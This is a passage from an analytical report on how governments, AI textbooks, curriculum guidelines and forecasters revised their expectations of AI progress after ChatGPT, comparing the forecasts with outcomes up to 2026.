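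Britain shows a similar pattern. A Labour government replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and six months later its action plan shifted the focus from risk, the subject of the 2023 papers, to growth. Evidence of AI's abilities, both beneficial and dangerous, grew stronger over that period, so it does not explain the change of emphasis.

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. The same Labour government was in office before and after, so a British election cannot explain the new name. The change came three weeks after Trump's inauguration, when Britain was seeking closer ties with his administration, though the timing alone does not prove a connection. That December, the institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that its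 mission had "sharpened and accelerated". In the same month, AISI published its judgement that AGI was plausible in the coming years, so the removal of "safety" from its name was not a sign of longer timelines.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ten months after the release of GPT-3. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, with strict rules for uses such as screening job applicants and none for general-purpose models. It was a poor fit for models like GPT-3, which have no single intended use. The proposal belongs at "absent" on the four-step scale.

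EU member states were working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release. Their common position on the AI Act already included such rules when they adopted it on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, so officials cannot have drafted them in response to ChatGPT. The European Parliament added its own rules for "foundation models" in June 2023, and Parliament and the member states agreed on a final version that December.

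The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The preamble lists possible dangers, including models that copy themselves and a loss of human control. GPT-4 was probably already above the threshold, so the Act covered models as large as those that already existed, as well as larger future ones. The Act belongs at "near-term", two steps above the 2021 proposal.

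### Von der Leyen's revision

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the clearest revision of any government leader on 20 May 2025, in a speech that had little to do with AI (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She was arguing for a more flexible EU budget. About 90% of the existing budget was committed from the start, and officials had designed it in 2019 and 2020 for what she called "a different world".

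She used AI as her example of how fast that world had changed. During the budget negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year." The quotations are from the text republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

Von der Leyen's remark therefore counts as "dated", and it is the only official statement discussed here to reach that step. Her new date, 2026, was 24 years earlier than the old one, 2050. If the earlier expectation dates from 2020, the remaining time fell from 30 years to one. Under the old date, 25 years would still have been left in 2025, so she shortened the wait by 96%. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts shortened theirs by about 35% between 2022 and 2023.

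It is unclear who "we" were in 2020. The estimate of 2050 was reasonable at the time: Metaculus's median forecast for weak AGI was also 2050, and AI Impacts' 2016 survey had put HLMI at 2061. The new date was much harder to justify. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked for the documents behind it and waited about three months for an answer. The Commission replied that it had relied on its departments' professional knowledge and a literature review, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The experts it named were the Turing Award-winning Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and three chief executives: Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA.

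On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). In their letter, they called the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reposted on the Czech blog *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They also wanted the Commission to examine companies' claims about their products and to seek impartial scientific evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).

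A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) wrote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that there were more than 200 signatories. They accused the Commission of basing policy on speculation and of relying on American executives during an investment bubble in the industry. Kris Shrishak works for the campaign group that had requested the documents, so the article continued the same campaign.

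The scientists were right about the basis for von der Leyen's statement. Amodei's company expected extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027, but Altman's remarks pointed to a date before 2029, and Huang had said in 2024 that AI might pass any human test within five years. Von der Leyen took the earliest of these forecasts and presented it as what "we expect". British officials had warned about this kind of source in 2023.

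The letter was less fair in leaving out Bengio, whom the Commission had also named. He had no AI product to promote and was one of the most prominent people warning about the technology. But the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chaired and which was published four months before the speech, said that progress over the coming months and years "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid". A reader could have concluded from this that 2026 was possible, but not that it was the year to expect.

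The signatories also complained that the executives' statements lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof". Forecasts can rest on evidence, but nobody can prove one in advance, so requiring proof would have ruled out 2050 as well as 2026. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That surely counts as approaching human reasoning in at least one demanding field, though METR's staff still found AI's judgement weak on open-ended research. "Approach" is too vague to settle the matter, but 2026 looks much closer to the truth than 2050, even though von der Leyen had weak evidence for her forecast.

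She had led the Commission since December 2019, so there was no change of government between the two expectations. It is hard to find any law that changed because of the newer expectation. Her case for a flexible budget would also have held if she had expected a later date. On 19 November 2025, nine days after the scientists' letter, the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by more than a year, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. It would probably have moved faster if it had firmly expected human-like reasoning within months.

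### China

China's State Council, the central government, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets cover China's position and the size of its industry, but none forecasts when AI will match people. The plan should therefore be classed as "absent" or, at most, "distant", although it contains more dates than most Western strategies.

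A first sign of change came on 28 April 2023, when the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leading committee, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. The statement counts as "near-term" if the Politburo meant artificial general intelligence. Otherwise, it shows only that Chinese leaders had noticed the new models.

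The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 again set dates for adoption. The State Council wanted AI agents and other new intelligent devices and applications to reach more than 70% of potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, followed by an "intelligent society" by 2035. The government must expect agents to become dependable enough for nearly everyone to use, so the policy counts as "near-term". But the 2030 target is not a date for AGI, because agents could be in use everywhere and still fall well short of human experts. It isn't comparable with Anthropic's 2027 date, which concerns how capable AI is rather than how widely people use it.

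### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. Thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel, but the writers are independent and the text does not bind any government. Several editions cover the same question, so readers can compare them to see how an official consensus changes.

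The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) said that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. They disagreed largely about scaling, or training models with more computing power and data. Optimists expected scaling to fix problems such as unreliability, while sceptics thought new discoveries would be necessary.

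The first full edition followed in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts. In its main text, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio 2025) still gave a range from slow to extremely rapid progress, but it was more definite about computing power. If trends continued, some models would be trained with about 100 times as much compute by the end of 2026 as the largest of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The interim edition had given 40 to 100 times for 2026. Both editions assumed growth of about fourfold a year, so the new figures do not reflect a faster trend. The 2030 figure extends the same trend by four years (4^6.6 is roughly 10,000).

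The International AI Safety Report was completed on 5 December 2024, fifteen days before OpenAI announced o3. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note under his own name saying that o3 had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or accelerate. The note appeared about six weeks after the announcement, which is very fast for an intergovernmental project. But only Bengio had revised his view. The text agreed by the wider group did not change, and he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since it was written.

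By autumn 2025 the organisers had concluded that one edition a year was too slow, and they started publishing shorter updates in between. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted that important changes could take only months, or sometimes weeks. They reported that the best models' time horizon at 50% success had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year. They also stressed that models did much worse on realistic workplace tasks than on standard tests.

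The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026 and was the first to give specific years. It projected that AI would improve across many specialised fields by 2028–2030, and noted that if current trends continued, AI would reach research-level performance across specialised sciences within the next few years. It also noted that experts disagreed about how far and how fast this would go. All the editions count as "near-term", but this one comes close to "dated". AI reached research level in mathematics eight months after the report appeared.

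A forecast that ranges from slow to extremely rapid progress rarely needs revision, because almost any result would fall within it. The wording suits a document that experts with opposing views, nominated by thirty governments, have to accept. As a result, the editions differ mostly in their descriptions of what AI can already do, and very little in their forecasts.

### How long statements, new bodies and laws took

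The lag after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 differed greatly between government statements, institutions and laws. The numbers in brackets are months after the release.

| | First near-term statement | New public body | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | October 2023 (11) | November 2023 (11) | None by the end of 2025 |
| United States, federal | October 2023 (11) | November 2023 (11) | None by December 2026 |
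| European Union | September 2023 (9) | January 2024 (14) | In force August 2024 (20); duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 (32) |
| China | April 2023 (5), if the Politburo meant AGI | February 2025 (26) | August 2023 (8), mainly on content |

The EU made its first statement in September 2023, when von der Leyen used her annual address to quote a warning from AI scientists and executives about the risk of extinction, and said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. China's new body is a network of existing research institutions that represents the country in international work on AI safety.

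Governments changed their statements about as quickly as researchers changed their forecasts. AI Impacts collected the answers that moved its HLMI date 13 years earlier in October 2023, the same month as the British papers and the American executive order. Metaculus forecasters had made most of their revision by the previous spring. Governments reacted when the public did, although the evidence would have allowed them to react sooner. The British and American responses came about 40 months after GPT-3 and about 18 months after the less noticed advances of spring 2022.

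Governments created new bodies almost immediately where they could do so without legislation. Britain had already set up a small taskforce in spring 2023, and AISI grew out of it that November. The United States created its own institute the same week, inside an existing agency. Both institutes could hire staff and test models, but they could not give companies orders.

Laws took far longer. The EU was comparatively fast only because lawmakers could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they had been debating since April 2021. The resulting AI Act came into force more than three years after it was proposed, and it delayed fines for developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. China's rules of August 2023 came quickest, but they apply to AI services offered to the public, deal mostly with the content those services may produce, and do not depend on any view of how capable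 AI will become.

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In the United States, the reporting rule in Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2025, 34 months after ChatGPT's release, California's governor signed the first American law written specifically for the most advanced models.

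Delays of this length matter more as forecasts shorten. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress had passed it in early December 2026, those measures would have started in June 2028. That is three months after OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher and at least five months after the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman one.

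## How long did textbooks take to change?

Textbooks can take longer to change than laws. The EU's AI Act came into force 20 months after ChatGPT's release, but four years after the release the standard AI textbook was still sold in its 2020 edition. Most textbooks explain how AI systems work without predicting when they will match people, so the date when a new technology enters the text is often the only sign of a revised timeline.

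### Russell and Norvig on language

More than 1,400 schools have used the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its third edition came out in 2009 and its fourth in 2020.

In 2009, a program could answer questions fairly well just by counting words. In the section *Information Retrieval*, Russell and Norvig described ASKMSR, one of the best question-answering systems of its day. To answer "Who killed Abraham Lincoln?", it searched the web for phrases such as "killed Abraham Lincoln", counted the one-, two- and three-word sequences in the results, and kept those that looked like a person's name. The program had no knowledge of what killing is, but the web was so large that someone had probably stated the answer in simple words.

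The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2021) has a whole chapter on deep learning for language. It covers the transformer, which is the network design behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text before it is adapted to a task. Two of the researchers who created BERT, an influential 2018 language model, contributed to the chapter. The textbook was therefore close to the state of the art when it went to press, but its newest figures are from 2019, and OpenAI released GPT-3 within weeks of the book's publication.

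### Russell and Norvig on human-level AI

In the 2009 edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig introduced the terms "human-level AI" and "AGI". They quoted the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years, but they included no survey of researchers' expectations. In the fourth edition, they added interviews with AI experts, whose target years for human-level AI ranged from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099. They also gave a date of 2066 from AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

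The interviews are weak evidence. Martin Ford conducted them for a 2018 book published by Packt, and he called the resulting survey very informal. Five people declined to guess a year, leaving 18 answers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200, but excluding his answer would bring the mean forward only to 2093.

Russell and Norvig gave the survey's median date as 2066, but it was 2061. They also wrote that 50% of respondents thought human-level AI could happen by then, which mistakes a probability for a share of people. If every researcher had given a 50% chance by 2061, the average probability would have been 50%, but all of them would have thought it could happen by then.

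Russell and Norvig advised readers not to take these predictions too seriously, citing psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than amateurs at predicting world events. The warning was sensible, but a student who opens the fourth edition in December 2026 still finds only dates that experts gave eight to ten years earlier. AI Impacts' median had moved to 2047 by 2023.

The printed dates don't show what Russell and Norvig now believe. In October 2023, Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, another Google researcher, argued in the magazine *Noema* that the leading language models were already a form of AGI. By 2020, Russell and Norvig had already rejected the standard approach of giving a machine a fixed objective, and wanted machines that are uncertain about what people want. But they acknowledged that almost all the technical material in their book still reflected the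 old approach, because almost all AI research did.

### The wait for a fifth edition

In summer 2026 the publisher, Pearson, still listed the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig and no fifth. It also sells a "Global Edition" dated July 2024 (Russell and Norvig 2024), which is the fourth edition too. The maintainers of *aima python*, the code that accompanies the book, also treated the fourth edition as current. A new edition could still be in preparation but unannounced.

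A four-year wait is normal for this book. Its editions carry the copyright years 1995, 2003, 2010 and 2021, so the gaps between them were 8, 7 and 11 years. For an event that falls at a random moment in that period, the average wait until the next edition is

(8² + 7² + 11²) ÷ (2 × (8 + 7 + 11)) = 4.5 years.

The gaps are squared because an event is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, and the wait is then longer. The true average is somewhat higher, since an event in the last months before printing usually happens too late to be included. The lack of a fifth edition is therefore not evidence that Russell and Norvig have ignored ChatGPT.

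If the next gap between editions matches one of the earlier three, the fifth edition will be dated between 2028 and 2032. If OpenAI or the AI Futures Project is right about when AI will automate AI research, that could happen before the fifth edition comes out.

### Online drafts

Dan Jurafsky and James H. Martin have avoided the print cycle by posting drafts of the third edition of *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on language technology, on a public website, often releasing a new version once or twice a year. The last contents list from before ChatGPT (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) has no chapter on large language models, although GPT-3 was already a year and a half old. The lecture slides *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) and *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) record two later drafts. The January 2026 chapter is *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), and the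 newest release is *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

| Draft | Main place of pretrained or large language models |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2021 | Chapter 11, on transfer learning |
| 3 February 2024 | Chapter 10, on transformers |
| 20 August 2024 | Chapter 10, "Large Language Models" |
| 6 January 2026 | Chapter 7, "Large Language Models" |
| 19 August 2026 | Chapter 1, and the title of the first of three volumes |

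Jurafsky and Martin's textbook draft of 5 January 2024 had new chapters on large language models and related subjects. The first revision therefore took at most about 13 months from ChatGPT's release, roughly as long as a printed book could have taken. Publishing drafts online let them keep revising, and by August 2026 they had reorganised the whole textbook around large language models and moved parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, to the third volume.

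Continual revision seems to have made *Speech and Language Processing* harder to finish. In an August 2020 progress note, Jurafsky and Martin (2020) planned to complete the book in late 2021. By December 2021, they were answering the question of when it would be finished with "Don't ask", and their answer was the same in August 2026.

Publishing online also doesn't make a textbook faster to write. The August 2026 contents list includes a chapter on agents marked "not written yet", although coding agents had been finishing large jobs since around the start of the year. AI may help with the writing. Jurafsky and Martin used Claude Opus 5 to suggest exercises and look for mistakes in the first eight chapters, and it found many. None of the chapters they list is about forecasting or the future of AI, so they have changed the book a great deal without ever stating a timeline.

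### New books

Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* came out on 5 December 2023, almost exactly a year after ChatGPT. Prince had left his job in 2021 to write it, and ChatGPT appeared when he was roughly halfway through. In an interview with his former employer, RBC Borealis, he compared the work to writing 50 conference papers in a row. If he had started after ChatGPT's release and worked at the same speed, the book would have come out at about the end of 2024.

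Prince knew how quickly a textbook can become outdated. His previous book, on computer vision, came out in June 2012. Later that year AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images far better than earlier systems, took the field in a completely different direction. For the new book he tried to predict which methods would last, which is different from predicting when AI will match people. He left out recurrent neural networks, an older design for handling text, because he doubted they would matter much by the time most people read it.

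*Understanding Deep Learning* (Prince, 2023) is mainly technical and begins with supervised learning and simple neural networks. A chapter on ethics, written with the philosopher Travis LaCroix, covers alignment, misuse and bias. In an interview, Prince gave no date for human-level AI and said he hoped the book would one day be a record of what people understood about deep learning in 2023.

Two other new textbooks appeared in the same period. Christopher and Hugh Bishop's *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* was out by November 2023 and is also mainly technical. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* at the end of 2024. It includes a section on the speed of AI development, as one would expect of a safety textbook. New books cannot show a change in views because they have no earlier editions to compare with.

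### The 2023 curriculum guidelines

Guidelines for university courses affect more students than any single textbook does. About once a decade, two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, recommend what computer science students should learn. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) joined them for the latest version, ACM's *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024).

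According to Aly, Becker and colleagues (2024) in *Computer Science Curricula 2023 (CS2023)*, the three societies set up their task force in early 2021. ACM's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes three years of work by more than ninety people, who ran over seventy surveys and put most subject areas through at least two rounds of review. The final report is dated January 2024, about 14 months after ChatGPT's release.

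ChatGPT came out while the CS2023 task force was still revising its drafts. *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, by AAAI's two representatives, Eaton and Epstein, reports that large language models came into wide use in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version. The task force considered it essential to add them. It also required 16 hours of AI teaching for every computer science student, up from none in the 2013 guidelines.

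Language models take up a small part of those 16 hours. Search methods, such as finding the shortest path through a network, get five hours and machine learning gets four. Another three hours cover the basics of generative models, case studies and ethics. When the task force showed a nearly final version to AAAI's members in October 2023, some thought it neglected classical AI, while others called it archaic for neglecting modern deep learning. The task force then added material on both.

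ACM's *Generative AI and the Curriculum* (2024) said it was "too early to confidently predict" how generative AI would change computer science education, though it anticipated that AI would take over work that is intellectually challenging but mechanical. It also said that AI could produce "simple programs" and that students still had to learn programming to check them. Coding agents have since gone far beyond simple programs. The argument about checking has held up better, because someone still has to judge whether a large program does what its users need.

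The task force wanted the guidelines to last ten years, until about 2033, so it had to assume something about the speed of AI progress, though the guidelines give no date for human-level AI. Eaton and Epstein expected AI to keep changing rapidly, so the task force concentrated on essential techniques and left teachers to choose current applications. That approach works if the essentials stay the same, but it would work much less well if, before 2033, AI could do most of the jobs the students are training for.

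Some of the people responsible for the guidelines reconsidered them without waiting ten years. *Computer Science Curricula CS2023 Revisited in Light of Generative AI* (Kumar, Blumenthal et al., 2026) returned to the guidelines at a computing education conference in February 2026. Amruth Kumar had co-chaired the task force for ACM. The paper is only two pages long, so it opened a discussion rather than replacing the guidelines.

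### Why the lags differ

The table counts months from ChatGPT's release.

| Text | First new or revised version | Lag in months | Treatment of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | None by December 2026 | 48 so far | Dates from 2016 and 2018, with a warning |
| Jurafsky and Martin | January 2024 or earlier | 13 at most | No chapter on it |
| Prince | December 2023 | 12 | A chapter on ethics |
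| Bishop and Bishop | November 2023 | 11 | Mainly technical |
| Hendrycks | End of 2024 | about 24 | A section on the speed of development |
| ACM guidelines | January 2024 | about 14 | No date |

The shortest lags in the table are partly due to luck. Prince and the curriculum task force had both started in 2021, so they could still change their texts when ChatGPT arrived. Russell and Norvig had finished an edition two and a half years before ChatGPT. How long a textbook takes to reflect a capability jump therefore depends heavily on where its authors are in their writing cycle, and is weak evidence of how quickly they noticed the jump.

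Authors also have a good reason to prefer settled material, because a forecast may be out of date before the book is printed, while a chapter on 1960s search methods will still be correct in 2030. Prince regretted things he had put into his first book more than things he had left out, since a later edition can add a topic but removing one is harder. Russell and Norvig set out to cover seventy years of research, and only 22% of the works they cite in the fourth edition appeared after 2010.

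Students may meet new material long after a textbook is published, because teachers have to rebuild their courses around it. ACM's *Institutional Challenges* (2024) describes keeping courses current as a significant demand on educators' resources. The lags in the table exclude this delay, which probably varies widely between universities. They also come from a few well-known computing texts in English, far too few to give a typical figure for textbooks in general. Books on law, economics or medicine are revised on different schedules, and their authors have had less reason to follow AI closely.

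## Were the revisions large enough?

Most of the revisions of 2022 and 2023 were too small, judging by the forecasts that have come due since. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public still expected slower progress than AI made in 2025 and 2026, especially in mathematics. But events have moved more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario projected, and several of company executives' predictions did not come true by the dates they gave. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy have been right so far.

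### What near-term forecasts can test

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2050 until AGI arrives or 2050 passes, but many of the people who gave such dates also forecast test scores or company revenue a year or two ahead. Forecasters with sound expectations should be too high about as often as too low, so repeated underestimates would suggest that they expect too little of AI.

Counting the misses can exaggerate the evidence that forecasts were too low. If ten median forecasts were sound and independent, all ten outcomes would land above them about once in 1,000 times. But forecasts of AI over the same 18 months are not independent, because one unexpected improvement in training methods can raise every score at once. If the outcomes always moved together, all ten would land above the forecasts half the time. The actual probability is somewhere between these two, and a miss from a different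 year adds more evidence than another miss from the same year.

Test scores may also be a poor guide to how far away AGI is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. People who expect scores to rise quickly can still hold such timelines if they doubt that the scores measure progress towards human-level AI. Their score forecasts could therefore be accurate even if their AGI timelines are wrong, and vice versa.

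Recorded forecasts at least protect against hindsight bias. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. He complains that people now respond to each new AI ability by saying that nobody ever denied it would come, although they had denied it themselves.

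### Todd's review of eighteen months

In October 2026 Todd compared the forecasts of the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and they were only slightly so.

Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could also score his own forecasts. FrontierMath, in the table below, is a set of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Annualised revenue is the current rate of revenue scaled to a full year.

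| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
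| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

His forecasts for the first two were higher than most other people's, and AI still passed both a year early. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and the other two were much too low. He may have been too optimistic only about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026.

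Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. While a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds two points each time will quickly fall behind.

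The LEAP panel seems to have made a similar mistake about time horizons. In April 2026, when the best models could complete 90-minute tasks with 80% success, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long these tasks would be by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. With 8.4 months left, those answers match the doubling time of about seven months that METR had found for 2019 to 2025:

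1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.4 hours.

At the more recent doubling time of about four months, the answer would have been

1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 4) ≈ 6.4 hours.

Panelists answered as if the older, slower trend still held, though they may not have done this calculation. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The measure is shaky at this length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the team had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3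 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the case that rapid growth in 2024 and 2025 should have shocked anyone. It matters less for the LEAP forecasts, since difficulty rises fairly steadily with length beyond half an hour.

Applying the size of these misses directly to AGI would be a mistake. FrontierMath rose to 94% about four times as fast as Todd had expected. If AI as a whole were moving four times as fast as the LEAP experts thought, the 24 years between 2026 and their AGI date of 2050 would shrink to six, and AGI would arrive in 2032. That correction is much too large, because the factor of four comes from the fastest-moving field. A computer can check FrontierMath answers, and developers can train models on such problems far more easily than on work with no clear measure of success. In METR's November tests, models also fell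 short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

### The mathematics forecasts

The largest forecasting error concerned famous open problems. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

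AI did it in less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. It announced hundreds of further solutions in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) names both Millennium Prize problems among those that mathematicians had resolved "with substantial help from AI systems". The human help might disqualify the Riemann hypothesis under the survey's strict wording, but a forecast of 2054 would still look much too late.

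The LEAP experts answered an easier question in 2025, because AI only had to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the panel's 2030 figure as 20%. A straight line between these two forecasts reaches 50% in about 2037. That is 17 years earlier than the surveyed researchers' date, partly because the question was easier and perhaps partly because the panel answered later and had seen more.

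The two groups look much closer if one asks what chance they gave to the event happening as soon as it did. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p within T years, and the chance is the same every year. The chance within the first t years is then

1 − (1 − p)^(t/T).

| Forecaster | Stated forecast | Implied chance by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 4% |
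| LEAP experts, 2025 | 20% by 2030 | 4% |
| Todd, 2025 | 7% by December 2027 | 3% |

Assuming a constant chance is crude, but only a very different curve would turn 4% into a good forecast. A median date 17 years earlier barely improved the forecast on this question. One event that was given a 4% chance does not prove a forecaster wrong, but the low figure is harder to excuse because the same people were also too low on most of the other measures.

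Many LEAP members who gave low probabilities based them on the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize was announced. One specialist thought that AI could apply known techniques but could not do creative work of this kind at all, which was a reasonable reading of the models of 2025. Todd had similarly expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing original insight.

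Mathematicians were as surprised as AI researchers. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems used a technique he had developed in a distant branch of mathematics. Most specialists had not foreseen this either, so the forecasters' error was not simply a failure to consult them.

Even in June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the September solution did not immediately resolve it. Waiting for publication might explain a year or two of the gap between that solution and the median forecast, but not all nine years. Only 17 people had forecast, so the median is weak evidence of wider opinion.

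Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted such progress. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". When many people make bold forecasts, a few will be right by luck, so Schmidt's success is a weak reason to trust his other dates.

### A survey that came close

The best evidence against the idea that everyone was too slow comes from a survey of forecasts for 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes 421 respondents who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. After the year had ended, Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

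| Test | Best score at the start, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Respondents badly underestimated progress on Cybench, expecting a rise of 27 points when the score rose by 47. Some had thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of closer scrutiny.

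Two details make the record less impressive. OpenAI announced o3 halfway through the survey, and its FrontierMath score of 24% was twelve times the previous best. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast for 2025 from people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. Later respondents had been able to see the jump before they answered. The RE-Bench result also comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

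The respondents were also far from a representative sample of researchers. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their accuracy therefore supports people with very early dates, not the institutions that had moved their dates to the 2040s. The respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was even higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, although he answered at least seven months later.

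The forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them a starting figure that was some months out of date, which explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a corrected starting figure and threefold growth, at the high end of what people expected, would still have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

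### *AI 2027* against events

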